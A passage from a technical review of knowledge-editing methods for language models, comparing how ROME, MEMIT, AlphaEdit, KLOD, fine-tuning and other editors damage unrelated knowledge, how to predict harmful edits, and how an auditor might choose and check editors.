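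| Distance between old and new answer | ROME, recall | ROME, R | MEMIT, recall | MEMIT, R | PMET, recall | PMET, R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.8 | 1.84 | −1.2 | 1.85 | −1.0 | 1.83 |
| 2 | −67.0 | 21.89 | −51.9 | 7.49 | −43.4 | 6.14 |
| 3 | −76.1 | 26.52 | −64.0 | 8.35 | −44.3 | 5.75 |
| 4 | −77.9 | 28.68 | −70.3 | 7.70 | −52.7 | 6.31 |

Moving the answer by one place did almost no harm, while moving it by two destroyed most of the model's knowledge. Beyond two places, the losses grew more slowly. Under the interference formula, distance may matter because neighbouring entities have similar representations. A nearby answer therefore needs only a small change in value, and the value at every other key changes by a fraction of that amount.

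For corrective ROME edits, R accounted for about 90% of the variation in lost accuracy. R is less useful for comparing editors. A MEMIT edit over four places had about a third of the R of a ROME edit over two places, but lowered recall slightly more. Nishi and colleagues say that R rises with distance for every editor, but for MEMIT and PMET, R hardly changed after two places while recall kept falling.

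R also counts uniform scaling as distortion. It would equal 1 if all distances doubled, even though the ring would keep its shape. The published values may be percentages, because a plain ratio of 1.84 would mean very large distortion in a model that had lost less than two points of recall.

The size of the losses can't carry over to ordinary language models, since a single ROME edit rarely causes comparable losses in GPT-J. The small model represents 2,048 entities in internal states with only 24 dimensions, so overlap is hard to avoid.

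### The same pattern in pretrained models

Nishi and colleagues looked for the effect in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which represents the months of the year as a ring in its middle layers. They used MEMIT to change answers to prompts such as "January is followed eight months later by the month of". The new answers were one, two or three months too early. For each distance they made 36 edits, in consecutive batches of four.

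As the distance grew, the ring became more distorted and the model's score on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, gradually fell. The drop in score matters more, because an edit to the calendar should change the ring of months somewhat. The ring also became more distorted with distance in Mamba-2.8B, a non-transformer language model, but that model couldn't be tested on reasoning because it had no instruction tuning.

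A third experiment, on facts that don't form a ring, used ROME to change the country that GPT-2-XL assigns to each of 25 European cities. The new country was either the closest or the most distant of the other countries on the model's internal map. R was about 15% higher on average with the most distant country. This difference is modest and concerns the map, not the model's answers.

### AlphaEdit's projection as a test

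If edits do harm by changing the outputs for other keys, preventing those changes should reduce the harm. AlphaEdit tries to do this with a projection:

1. It collects the keys of 100,000 Wikipedia facts as the columns of a matrix K₀.
2. It finds the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ, which are perpendicular directions in the space of keys. Each has an eigenvalue that measures how much the sampled keys use it.
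3. It builds a matrix P that keeps only the directions with eigenvalues below 0.01.
4. It restricts the weight change to those directions by replacing Δ with ΔP.

If the sampled keys had no component in the remaining directions, ΔPK₀ would be exactly zero and the matrix would give the same output as before for every sampled key. Such directions are unlikely to exist, because 100,000 keys are more than enough to span a space like that of Llama-2-7B's keys, which has 11,008 dimensions. AlphaEdit therefore needs the cut-off, which allows the outputs for the sampled keys to change. The squared changes across all these outputs can add up to as much as 0.01 times the squared norm of the update, and the possible change grows as updates accumulate.

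Projection works well only if the directions it treats as free are almost unused. In the two-dimensional example, C has eigenvalues 9 and 1, so a strict rule would leave no free direction and no edit would be possible. A cut-off of 2 would free the second direction. To give k = (3, 1) its full change using that direction alone, the edit would need a p of −1 for (3, −1) and 2 for (0, 2), compared with 0 and 1 under ROME. The projection would perfectly protect a key such as (3, 0), for which ROME's p is 0.5, but the mean of p² over ordinary keys would double from 0.5 to 1.

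The guarantee doesn't cover keys from program code or another language unless they lie in the same directions as the Wikipedia keys. It also doesn't cover prompts that mention the edited subject, because the edit deliberately changes the output at the subject's token, and attention can carry that change to the rest of the text. Facts from earlier edits aren't guaranteed to stay the same either, though a penalty discourages changes to them.

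Fang and colleagues compared AlphaEdit with MEMIT after 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100. These are the Neighbourhood Scores, with the share of MEMIT's loss that AlphaEdit avoided:

| Model | Unedited | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | Loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 89.5% | 51.6% | 67.9% | 43% |
| GPT-J | 83.1% | 63.6% | 75.5% | 61% |
| GPT-2-XL | 78.5% | 60.5% | 66.4% | 33% |

AlphaEdit's edits also succeeded more often, so it didn't gain locality by editing less. In a more direct test, Fang and colleagues added only the projection to MEMIT, to RECT and to PRUNE, an editor that limits how much edits can distort the matrix. This improved general ability by an average of 43%. These results support the interference account, but much of the damage remains even with projection.

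AlphaEdit did worse in later tests. In *KLOD*'s comparison, 3,000 AlphaEdit edits lowered the average of five benchmarks from 62.1% to 25.5% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 54.8% to 17.5% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Anand also saw AlphaEdit collapse on the same Qwen model. Developers of a competing editor may not tune AlphaEdit carefully, but here two separate groups found the same failure. In Nishi and colleagues' small model, AlphaEdit still lowered recall by 66 points when an edit moved the answer four places, perhaps because the model's 2,048 entities leave almost no direction unused.

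### Fine-tuning and the target tokens

Fine-tuning doesn't use C. For a single token, one step of gradient descent on W changes the outputs for other keys in proportion to kᵀk′. Dividing by the edited key's own change gives the identity column of the first table, so keys that share common directions with the edited subject get no special protection. Longer answers and modern optimisers complicate the calculation but don't add this protection.

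The training objective creates two further problems. Fine-tuning usually minimises cross-entropy, which for one token is −log P(target). This loss keeps falling as the probability approaches 1, so training overfits to the target tokens and keeps raising the probability of "Rome" long after it has become the model's answer. Cross-entropy also doesn't constrain how the remaining probability is divided among other words.

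In this invented example, two edited models give "Rome" the same probability:

| Next word | Before | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rome | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Paris | 0.60 | 0.067 | 0.01 |
| Lyon | 0.20 | 0.022 | 0.01 |
| London | 0.10 | 0.011 | 0.08 |

Both models have a cross-entropy of 0.105. Model A keeps the other words in their original proportions, while model B now gives London a higher probability than Paris. If we leave out "Rome" and rescale the other probabilities to add up to 1, the KL divergence from the original is 0 for model A and about 1.22 for model B.

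*KLOD* proposes a training objective of the same name that addresses both problems. It has three parts:

- The first part raises the target's probability only until it reaches a threshold, normally 0.85.
- The second penalises changes in the proportions of the other words, using the KL divergence just described.
- The third penalises any change in the model's predictions at earlier positions in the edit prompt.

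Its developers made 3,000 CounterFact edits to one matrix in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and then removed parts of the objective. The training passes repeatedly over the whole set of edits, so it is closer to batch editing, although they call it sequential. Edit success stayed above 99% throughout. Locality is token-by-token agreement with the unedited model on unrelated prompts, and general ability is the average score on five benchmarks.

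| Training objective | Paraphrase accuracy | Locality | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full KLOD | 47.4% | 44.8% | 60.8% |
| Without the penalty at earlier positions | 52.1% | 41.3% | 60.7% |
| Without the penalty on other words | 52.7% | 9.2% | 60.8% |
| Threshold only | 61.7% | 2.0% | 44.2% |
| Cross-entropy | 55.8% | 1.9% | 41.9% |

Either penalty alone restored most of the model's general ability, but only the penalty on other words restored much locality. This suggests that the two kinds of damage have partly different causes. The penalties differed less on zsRE, where locality was about 51% with cross-entropy, 81–82% with either penalty alone and 86% with both.

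The penalty on other words helped most with answers to which the unedited model assigned a low probability. On CounterFact, adding the penalty to the threshold raised locality by 46 points for the least likely quarter of new answers and by 33 points for the most likely quarter. zsRE showed no clear difference.

A threshold alone barely helped, but limiting overfitting mattered once the penalties were in place. Raising the threshold from 0.85 to almost 1 then lowered locality from 44.8% to 19.5% and raised paraphrase accuracy from 47.4% to 62.4%. Pushing the target harder therefore makes the edit work for more wordings but does more harm to unrelated knowledge.

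Weaker edits can't fully explain KLOD's advantage. It beat cross-entropy on both paraphrase accuracy and locality with the higher threshold, and on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct it did so with the normal threshold. But more than half of Llama-3's predictions on unrelated CounterFact prompts still changed.

### Causes tested by intervention

The strongest evidence for a cause comes from changing it directly and finding that the damage changes too. By that standard, ROME's key mismatch is the best-supported explanation, because correcting the keys removes the sudden collapses. Attention drift also has direct support, although restoring the original attention cut the wrong answer's probability by only about half.

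The experiments with AlphaEdit's projection and KLOD's penalties are also interventions, and they show that constraining an edit in these ways reduces damage, but they show less clearly why. Both constraints may also make the weight change smaller, and the published comparisons of edit success and paraphrase accuracy don't control for that. Comparing edits with equal update norms would help to separate the effect of a smaller change from the other effects of the constraints.

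Li and Chu deleted most of the entries in MEMIT's updates. Keeping only 20% of the entries didn't hurt the edits and slightly slowed the decline over 500 edits to Llama-2-7B. Because deleting entries also shrinks an update, this test also can't separate the effect of overlap between updates from the effect of their size. Another version, which first breaks the update into its main components and aims to preserve its norm, slowed the decline considerably more. That result is better evidence that overlap matters apart from size.

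The evidence that superposition causes the damage is mostly correlational. The formula proves that overlapping keys change a layer's output, but a changed output doesn't always produce a wrong answer. Hu and colleagues measured overlap without varying it, yet they call superposition the fundamental reason that long sequences of edits fail. Anand found that no single layer of a MEMIT edit reproduced the edit's effect on confidence, which further complicates the explanation because the formula describes one layer at a time.

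Representation shattering falls between the two. Nishi and colleagues varied the distance between the old and new answers, and both distortion and accuracy loss increased with it. But a greater distance also requires a larger update, which could cause both. They describe their evidence as compelling but don't claim to have proved causation. A stronger test would restore the original arrangement of representations in an edited model while keeping the new fact, then check whether the lost answers return.

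## Predicting which edits will do damage

Running all eight checks on every edit takes too long when there are thousands of edits, so an auditor needs a quick way to pick out the risky ones. Some warning signs are available before the editor calculates the weight change, such as the number of facts about the subject or the similarity between two facts' gradients or keys. Others depend on the weight change, and the auditor can measure its size or test it on a temporary copy of the model before deciding whether to keep it.

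Most studies of fact editing have shown only that a warning sign correlates with damage. To show that it predicts damage, researchers have to choose a threshold using one set of edits and then test it on edits they haven't yet examined.

### Subjects with many facts

Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, looked for warning signs in small models whose knowledge they controlled completely. They invented 200 entities and 50 relations, gave each one five names, and linked the entities in two kinds of graph. In an Erdős–Rényi graph, every pair of entities is equally likely to be linked, so most entities have a similar number of facts. In a Barabási–Albert graph, a few entities have many links and most have few, which is closer to real knowledge. The researchers wrote each fact as three tokens and trained GPT-2-style models with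 6, 12 or 24 layers on a fifth of the possible wordings. The models then answered about 99% of all the wordings correctly.

They then used ROME to replace the objects of single facts with a new entity. At least 99% of facts with the same relation but a different subject kept their original answers, but only 17% to 57% of the edited subject's other facts did, depending on the model. The shared key would lead us to expect this, since the subject comes first in every prompt and so its key is the same for every relation.

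Takahashi and colleagues measured the harm from each edit as the drop in the model's accuracy. The table shows the rank correlation of this drop with two properties. Edit intensity is how far the edit moves the subject's internal state, so it can be known only after the editor has calculated the update.

| Graph | Layers | Subject's number of links | Edit intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős–Rényi | 6 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
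| Erdős–Rényi | 12 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Erdős–Rényi | 24 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Barabási–Albert | 6 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Barabási–Albert | 12 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Barabási–Albert | 24 | 0.94 | −0.05 |

The correlations for links may be high simply because subjects with more facts have more to lose. If an edit destroys half of a subject's other facts, a subject with 40 loses 20 and a subject with 4 loses 2, even though each fact is equally fragile. The weak correlations in the Erdős–Rényi graph fit this explanation, because its subjects differ less in their number of facts. Reporting the share of each subject's facts that an edit destroyed would have shown whether the explanation is correct.

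The study did not test whether some relations or new objects make an edit more harmful. It did examine which of the subject's other facts suffer:

- Facts whose relation resembled the edited one were more likely to change in all six models. An edit to someone's birthplace may therefore threaten the place of death more than the occupation.
- Takahashi and colleagues also conclude that facts are at risk if their objects lie close to many others in the model's internal space. The evidence for this is weak. The difference was tiny in four models, reversed in one and clear only in the 24-layer Barabási–Albert model.
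- Affected facts had higher "distortion", which is how far the internal state behind the answer moved, relative to the movement of the subject's state. This calculation needs the edited model, and an answer can hardly change unless the state behind it moves, so distortion can't serve as an early warning.

All of these results describe the edits the researchers derived them from. The researchers did not try to predict the damage from unseen edits, and they tested only ROME.

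### Popular answers

In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied much newer Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 31 billion parameters. They updated the models with LoRA fine-tuning, so their results may not apply to ROME or MEMIT.

They built a collection of 432,562 facts by having a language model propose facts outward from a few starting points, then keeping those that Wikidata confirmed and that had one main correct answer. They defined a fact's popularity as the number of facts in the collection with the same object, so "The capital of France is Paris" is popular if Paris is the object of many other facts. This measure is only loosely related to fame, with rank correlations of 0.31 with mentions in Wikipedia and 0.24 with page views. It also differs from the measure used by Takahashi and colleagues, who counted the subject's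 links.

For each update, the researchers replaced a true object with a plausible false one and trained the model on 150 questions and answers stating the new fact, mixed with 500 about other things. They then sampled up to 30 facts at each distance from one to five links away and kept those the model had answered correctly before training. They measured the flip rate, which is the share of these facts the model got wrong after training.

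In all four models, popular facts flipped more often than rare ones. The paper shows the gap in charts but gives no overall effect size. Popularity itself may not be the cause, because popular objects may belong to particular relations, such as country, and the researchers did not control for relation.

The evidence that updates *to* popular facts do more harm is weaker. The pattern was clear only on Qwen3.5-9B, and results from the paper's test of a repair contradict it on that model. Without the repair, the average flip rate was 80.5% after updates to popular facts, 77.1% after updates to average ones and 85.1% after updates to rare ones. Each group had only ten updates, so these figures don't show that updates to rare facts do more harm, but they don't support the title's claim either.

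The flip rates are also suspiciously high. Even five links away, about 75% of the facts became wrong in that test. The edits could have caused general damage, or they could have changed the style of the answers, which would then fail the exact-match scoring. Zhang and colleagues asked 50 unrelated questions to rule out general damage but published no scores for them.

Across the study's four models, the flip rate was 63.5% for entities whose names closely resembled the updated entity's, compared with about 35% for entities with dissimilar names. Such close matches made up less than 1% of the pairs, so they account for few of the errors. Name similarity also no longer predicted flips when the researchers compared facts at the same distance from the same update. A few test questions about similarly named entities are still worth including.

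A repair method called PopAnchor penalises changes to the model's answers on a small set of popular facts unrelated to the update. Protecting 100 such facts lowered the average flip rate on Qwen3.5-9B from 79.8% to 68.0%, while protecting random facts lowered it to 74.7%. PopAnchor also gave the lowest flip rates on held-out facts after batches of 100 CounterFact updates. That experiment tested which facts to protect, but nobody has tested whether popularity can identify harmful updates in advance.

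### Surprising answers

The probability the model gives the new answer before editing is a sign that takes less computation to get, because it needs only one run of the model. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) taught models 1,320 short texts, one at a time, by ordinary gradient training. Each text contained one of 12 keywords. After learning that joy is associated with the colour vermilion, for example, a model might write that polluted water can be vermilion.

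Priming occurs when learning a text makes its keyword more likely in responses to other prompts on the same theme, such as other questions about colours. It is measured as the average of P(keyword after learning) / P(keyword before learning) over those prompts. Priming was common when the model had given the keyword a probability below about 1 in 1,000 in the text before learning it, and rare when the probability was higher.

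The relationship also held among the 110 texts that shared a keyword, which all had the same denominator, so the results aren't explained by dividing by a small probability, which could produce this pattern automatically. The score can still exaggerate the harm, since a rise from one in a million to one in ten thousand counts as a hundredfold increase, though few users would notice it.

Sun and colleagues did not test the threshold on texts separate from those they used to choose it. But it reappeared across keywords and in PaLM-2, Gemma and Llama models, so it is better replicated than the other signs. It remains untested on locate-then-edit methods, although *Representation Shattering in Transformers* found that the distance between old and new answers mattered for those methods.

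### Gradient similarity

If a model stores two facts in the same weights, changing one may change the other. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, measured this with

GradSim(x, y) = cos( ∇P(aₓ | qₓ), ∇P(a_y | q_y) )

Here q is a question about each fact, a is its answer before the edit, and ∇ is the gradient, the direction the weights would have to move to make that answer more likely. A result of 1 means the two directions are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated.

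The researchers edited GPT-2-XL and Llama-2-7B with ROME and MEMIT. GradSim had a correlation of up to 0.85 with how well the edit carried over to facts that should change. But the most relevant test of whether it predicts side effects is on facts that should stay the same, and there it had no significant correlation with the change in the answer's log probability.

Gradient similarity may still help predict some errors about the edited subject. After an edit that made Leonardo DiCaprio a Syrian citizen, the models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria", and gradient similarity between the plain and negated statements was very high. But the formula uses only the old answers, so an edit that moves the Louvre to Lyon would get the same score as one that moves it to Rome. Qin and colleagues reported only correlations and made no predictions for unseen edits.

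For ROME and similar editors, the key overlap p(k, k′) is easier to calculate because it needs no gradients. An auditor can use it to list the facts whose output at the edited layer will change most. *Knowledge in Superposition* did not test how often those facts become wrong.

### The layer mismatch in WilKE

An editor may have to make a large weight change because it is working in an unsuitable layer. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *WilKE*, proposed a measure of this mismatch. Written in terms of lengths, it is roughly

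mismatch = ‖v∗ − Wk‖ / (‖W‖ × ‖k‖)

The numerator is the size of the change the edit needs in the layer's output. If the subject's key k is short, the weights have to change more to produce the same change in output. WilKE calculates the mismatch for each layer and edits the layer where it is lowest. This requires a separate search for v∗ in every layer, or 48 searches for GPT-2-XL.

The idea came from ROME edits that made the weight norm jump. Hu and colleagues picked out 11 such edits on GPT-2-XL and 9 on GPT-J by hand, with 7 on both lists. Almost all the prompts begin with a one-word subject, as in "Nintendo is based in", and this pattern triggers ROME's key mismatch. The faulty code is a better explanation for the collapses than the choice of layer, which Hu and colleagues proposed, because correcting the code stops the collapses even when the edit stays in the same layer.

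After 1,024 sequential edits to GPT-2-XL, WilKE's edit success was 70.7%, against 15.8% for ROME and 92.5% for MEMIT. WilKE's locality was only 12.7%, so choosing a better layer did not prevent damage from accumulating. Hu and colleagues used the mismatch only to choose layers, and did not test whether a high mismatch predicts which unseen edits will be harmful.

### The size of the update

Once ROME has calculated v∗, the update norm takes almost no extra work:

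‖W′ − W‖ = ‖v∗ − Wk‖ × ‖C⁻¹k‖ / |(C⁻¹k)ᵀk|

Gupta and colleagues plotted 5,000 single edits to GPT-J by update norm and by the variety of words in ten generated texts. A small group of edits with very large norms was separate from the rest. In sequential editing with the original code, every collapse occurred at a fact from this group. The norm therefore predicted failures in a new setting, but only for the same facts.

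The corrected code doesn't produce norms as large as the old code did, so a threshold set for the old code would catch almost nothing. A typical norm doesn't show that an edit is safe, because the direction of the change also matters, as Anand showed with matched noise. The norm is most useful for finding outliers among edits made by the same editor to the same layers.

A short perplexity run takes a little longer but is more direct, because it measures damage to the model's output. It can miss narrow damage, however.

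### Forecasts tested on unseen updates

Research on ordinary fine-tuning offers a better experimental design. In *What Will My Model Forget?*, Jin and Ren (2024) corrected one wrong answer at a time in BART0 and FLAN-T5, models with 400 million to 3 billion parameters. They recorded which of about 3,600 examples from earlier training the model began to get wrong after each correction. In one case, correcting FLAN-T5's answer to a question about research methods made it misjudge whether two questions about losing weight were duplicates.

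"What Will My Model Forget?" describes models that forecast which examples a language model will forget after a correction. They were trained on some corrections and tested on others, including corrections from different tasks. A forecaster that predicted shifts in the language model's output scores worked on BART0 but failed on FLAN-T5. Another, which compared learned representations of the corrected example and the one that might be forgotten, did better across several set-ups. Retraining on the examples it flagged reduced forgetting more than retraining on random ones.

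This method predicts which examples an update will damage, but adding up the predicted losses would also give a score for the update itself. A similar study of fact editing would need to keep all edits to one subject in the same half of the data, so that the forecaster couldn't memorise risky subjects. It would also need a simple baseline, such as the model's confidence before editing, which beat the log-odds measure in Anand's test with MEMIT.

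### Why most flagged edits are harmless

Even an accurate screen produces mostly false alarms when harmful edits are rare. Suppose 4 edits in 1,000 cause collapse, and a screen catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 2% of the harmless ones. A second check then catches 99% of the harmful edits that reach it and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. All of these rates are illustrative. For 100,000 edits, they give:

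| | Cause collapse | Harmless | Share that cause collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| All edits | 400 | 99,600 | 0.4% |
| Flagged by the screen | 380 | 1,992 | 16% |
| Also flagged by the second check | 376 | 20 | 95% |

Rejecting every edit the screen flags would discard about five good edits for every bad one. The second check solves this problem if it measures something different. If both checks depended on the update norm, they would tend to flag the same harmless edits.

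Together, the two checks miss 24 of the 400 harmful edits. A sequence of 1,000 edits would have about a 21% chance of containing at least one such miss, so the auditor still needs to test the model at intervals.

A trial would also need at least 59 harmful edits to show with 95% confidence that a screen catches 95% of them, even if the screen missed none. At a rate of 4 harmful edits per 1,000, that means testing about 14,750 edits. HardEdit supplies harmful edits faster, but they all trigger the same fault in ROME's original code.

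### A sequence of checks and decisions

The limits in this procedure are examples, and an auditor should use trial edits to set the actual limits before starting. In sequential editing, the auditor has to take every measurement on the current model, because earlier edits may have changed the result.

1. Inspect the subject and prompt. If the editor is the original ROME code, change editor to a corrected version. If the model has no start marker and the prompt begins with a one-word subject, rephrase the prompt and test the fact in both positions. Flag any subject that has many facts or an earlier edit.
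2. Measure the new answer's probability. If it is below 1 in 1,000, rephrase the prompt if another natural wording makes the answer more likely. Otherwise flag the edit and continue. A low probability is no reason to reject an edit, because true news is often surprising.
3. Calculate the update without saving it. Flag it if its norm is in the top 2% for that editor and model. If the norm is hundreds of times the median, change editor.
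4. Apply the update to a temporary copy and measure perplexity on 50 fixed sentences. If perplexity rises by more than 10%, repeat the test on 1,000 sentences. If the rise persists, rephrase once, then change editor. If it doesn't, and the edit has no flags, apply it.
5. Test flagged edits, and a random sample of the others, more thoroughly. Ask about the subject's other facts, the facts with the highest key overlap and some popular facts, and compare the losses with those from a control edit. Read generated text as well, to catch the kind of topic drift that Pope and colleagues found. Apply the edit if the losses stay within the limit, and change editor if they don't.
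6. Reject the edit if the second editor also fails. Further attempts give a harmful edit more chances to pass by luck. If a check misses 5% of harmful edits, five independent attempts have a 23% chance of getting one through.

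## Choosing an editor by its side effects

When an edit fails the checks, the auditor must choose another editor to try. Published rankings are a poor guide because they vary with the model, the facts and the settings. An editor can also look safe simply because few of its edits work.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

To compare two editors, an auditor should use them to change the same facts in the same model, in the same order and the same batches. The auditor should tune each editor's settings for that model with equal effort, using facts outside the test, and then compare side effects at equal edit success and equal paraphrase success.

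Without that last condition, an editor that changes nothing would rank as the safest. In *EngramEdit*, Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026) made 2,000 sequential CounterFact edits to LongCat-Flash-Lite, a 68.5-billion-parameter model. One editor they tested, MoEEdit, is a locate-then-edit method for models that send each token through only a few of many sub-networks.

| Model | Edit success | Paraphrase success | Locality |
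|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 9.5% | 11.2% | 86.8% |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 15.3% | 12.5% | 83.3% |
| MoEEdit | 99.1% | 67.1% | 63.5% |
| Fine-tuning, no cap | 94.9% | 63.6% | 43.8% |

Constrained fine-tuning is much safer than MoEEdit when judged on locality alone, but it raised edit success by only 6 points, so it had little opportunity to do harm. A looser cap on the weights would have made more edits succeed and probably damaged more neighbouring facts.

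Most editors have a setting that controls their strength, such as the cap on weight changes or the weight given to old knowledge. The auditor can run each editor at several strengths and compare the results at the same paraphrase success. In an invented example, editor A loses 2 points of locality at 40% paraphrase success and 14 points at 90%, while editor B loses 8 points at 70%. A straight line between A's two results gives a loss of 9.2 points at 70%, slightly worse than B, even though A's weaker setting has the smallest loss of the three results. If one editor makes weaker edits and also does more damage, the auditor can rank the two without this step.

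### Weekly medical updates in MedKIT

Thede, Atri and colleagues (2026) ran one of the broadest recent comparisons of editors in *MedKIT*. Their benchmark contains 6,196 comparisons of cancer treatments, each stating that one treatment is superior to, inferior to or no different from another for a particular condition. The experiments used 283 results published since the start of 2025, divided into 48 weekly batches. Before editing, the models answered about 35% of the questions correctly, close to chance.

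The five models were Gemma-3-4B, Qwen-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and two medical models, MedGemma-4B and Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B. Each update had a locality probe, a question about a different condition, usually from the same group of cancers. CapTrack, a set of general tests, measured losses in competence (such as knowledge and reasoning), behavioural preferences and compliance with instructions and formats.

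For each edit, GRACE stores a replacement for one layer's output. WISE and MEMOIR add a side memory and a mechanism that controls when the model uses it. LoRA-Merge, O-LoRA and SEEKR train small LoRA matrices on each new batch. LoRA-Merge adds no further constraints, O-LoRA keeps successive updates at right angles to each other, and SEEKR replays earlier examples.

The table shows averages over the five models. The first three score columns show changes in points, and the last shows percentage losses in competence, preferences and compliance.

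| Method | Updated fact | Reworded question | Locality | CapTrack losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | −10.3 | −16.9 | −37.8 | 78.7 / 52.7 / 82.3 |
| MEMIT | +20.8 | +11.6 | −27.3 | 35.5 / 26.0 / 39.4 |
| GRACE | +46.0 | +0.5 | −0.4 | 3.6 / 3.9 / 1.8 |
| WISE | +14.5 | +7.2 | +0.3 | 10.2 / 5.0 / 11.2 |
| MEMOIR | +60.1 | +51.2 | +1.7 | 4.6 / 3.5 / 5.0 |
| In-context editing (IKE) | +50.8 | −0.6 | +1.2 | not measured |
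| LoRA-Merge | +51.2 | +38.6 | −6.4 | 5.3 / 3.8 / 3.5 |
| O-LoRA | +62.6 | +50.3 | −6.3 | 5.1 / 5.3 / 5.6 |
| SEEKR | +64.3 | +50.9 | −4.2 | 3.5 / 4.1 / 4.9 |

MEMIT and AlphaEdit did the most damage, but their edits were weaker than those of MEMOIR and the three training methods, so edit strength can't explain the damage. The small CapTrack losses are less certain. The score counts declines but ignores improvements, so random variation alone produces an apparent loss. The scores for GRACE, WISE and MEMOIR are also noisier because they come from a reduced version of the tests.

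The average locality loss for the three training methods comes mostly from one model, Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, on which they lowered locality by 21 to 31 points. On the other four models, none of the methods lowered it by more than 1.4 points. Thede and colleagues tuned the settings on the three general models and reused them for the medical ones, which may have contributed to the large loss, although MedGemma had no comparable loss.

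MEMIT's result on Qwen-3-4B shows why the auditor has to read longer answers too. Scores rose by 45.4 points on the updated facts and 36.4 on reworded questions, and locality fell by only 3.8. But when the model had to compare the two treatments in its own words, its score fell by 72.6 points on a 100-point scale.

MedKIT may be unusually hard for locate-then-edit methods. Its facts compare two treatments, so they have no obvious single subject to supply the key, and every edit has one of the same three answers. On WikiBigEdit, a benchmark of changing Wikidata facts, MEMIT lowered locality by an average of only 1.9 points on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3-4B, compared with 30 points for the same models on MedKIT. The settings and scoring also differed, so the form of the facts may not fully explain the gap.

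### Locate-then-edit methods

With the bug in the original ROME code fixed, a single locate-then-edit change rarely causes collapse. When it does harm, it typically damages the subject's other facts and answers that follow a mention of the subject. Damage to general ability usually appears as edits accumulate. But these editors are fairly quick, and many of their edits carry over to new wordings. Park and Jo needed about 70 minutes to edit 500 facts in LLaDA on one GPU, or about 8 seconds per fact.

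Fang and colleagues reported that general ability was largely unchanged after 3,000 edits with AlphaEdit. But AlphaEdit protects existing knowledge only approximately, and *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) describes how the resulting leakage into that knowledge accumulates over successive edits.

Studies disagree about whether models collapse by 10,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan found steady declines on several tasks after roughly 5,000 to 7,000 edits, but no complete collapse. In their tests, GPT-J almost fully recovered from a drop at 5,000 edits. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) reports that Llama-3's general abilities collapsed over 10,000 CounterFact edits made in batches of 100. By then, the dominant directions of the edited weights had also rotated substantially.

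The number of edits explains only part of the difference between studies:

| Study | Model | Edits | General ability with AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suresh and Hariharan | several | 10,000 | gradual decline |
| *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* | Llama-3 | 10,000 | collapse |
| Kwon and colleagues | OLMo-2, Llama-3 | 100 to 5,000 | stable |
| Kwon and colleagues, Wikipedia statistics | Qwen3 | 100 to 5,000 | near zero on mathematics and code |
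| Kwon and colleagues, their own statistics | Qwen3 | 100 to 5,000 | near the original level |
| Thede and colleagues | five models | 283 | severe loss |

The Qwen3 rows are the most useful because they differ only in the statistics. With Wikipedia statistics, the gap was already present at small numbers of edits, so accumulation can't be the main cause. The Wikipedia sample apparently didn't protect the directions that Qwen3 needs for mathematics and code. In Anand's runs, which used a reduced sample, Qwen2.5's performance also fell to chance after editing with AlphaEdit.

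Factual locality also varies between models. In *SCAN*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) made 1,000 CounterFact edits with AlphaEdit in batches of 100. Locality was 32.6% on Gemma-2-2B, 45.9% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 74.5% on Qwen3-8B, although the Qwen3 family lost its mathematics and code abilities in another study. An auditor who wants to use AlphaEdit should collect the statistics from text that covers the model's actual uses, then test those uses early in the editing sequence.

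Later training can also undo an edit. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) found that fine-tuning on unrelated data usually weakened edits, including AlphaEdit's. The paper suggests that training can freely overwrite the directions AlphaEdit uses because existing knowledge hardly depends on them. Anyone who fine-tunes an edited model should then retest the edits.

### Meta-learned editors

MEND typically damages facts about other subjects, and this can happen after one edit. Results for long sequences of edits conflict. MEND also requires training a second network before the first edit.

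Recent evidence on the side effects of meta-learned editors is scarce. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* includes MEND, but it tests how well edits survive later training. Thede and colleagues tested no meta-learned editor, so MedKIT is not evidence for or against using one.

### Fine-tuning with better settings

Constrained fine-tuning succeeds less often on paraphrases when the cap is tight, and it can damage generated text when many small changes accumulate. Park and Jo's comparison is one of the fairer ones because they first chose settings that preserved general ability. With those settings, constrained fine-tuning on LLaDA learned the original wording but did substantially worse on paraphrases than their adapted MEMIT.

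Other recent results are more favourable to fine-tuning. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* that earlier studies used it badly. Those studies trained the model on one fact until it had learned it, then moved to the next without returning, so later facts could overwrite earlier ones. Ordinary training passes repeatedly over the whole set and averages the gradients of several facts at each step. Restoring that procedure substantially improved the edits.

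They also searched for a better choice of weights to train and combined the two changes in a method called LocFT-BF. By their own account, it handled 100,000 edits, and models of up to 72 billion parameters, without sacrificing general ability. Repeated passes require all the facts to be available together, so the method suits edits that arrive in a batch better than a steady stream of them.

MedKIT supports the view that well-tuned fine-tuning can rival specialised editors. SEEKR had the largest gain on updated facts, nearly matched MEMOIR on reworded questions and lost less than 5% on each CapTrack measure. However, SEEKR trains added LoRA matrices without FT-L's cap, so its results are not evidence for constrained fine-tuning. The model's use of documents also still needs testing, because gentle LoRA training made it worse in Anand's experiments.

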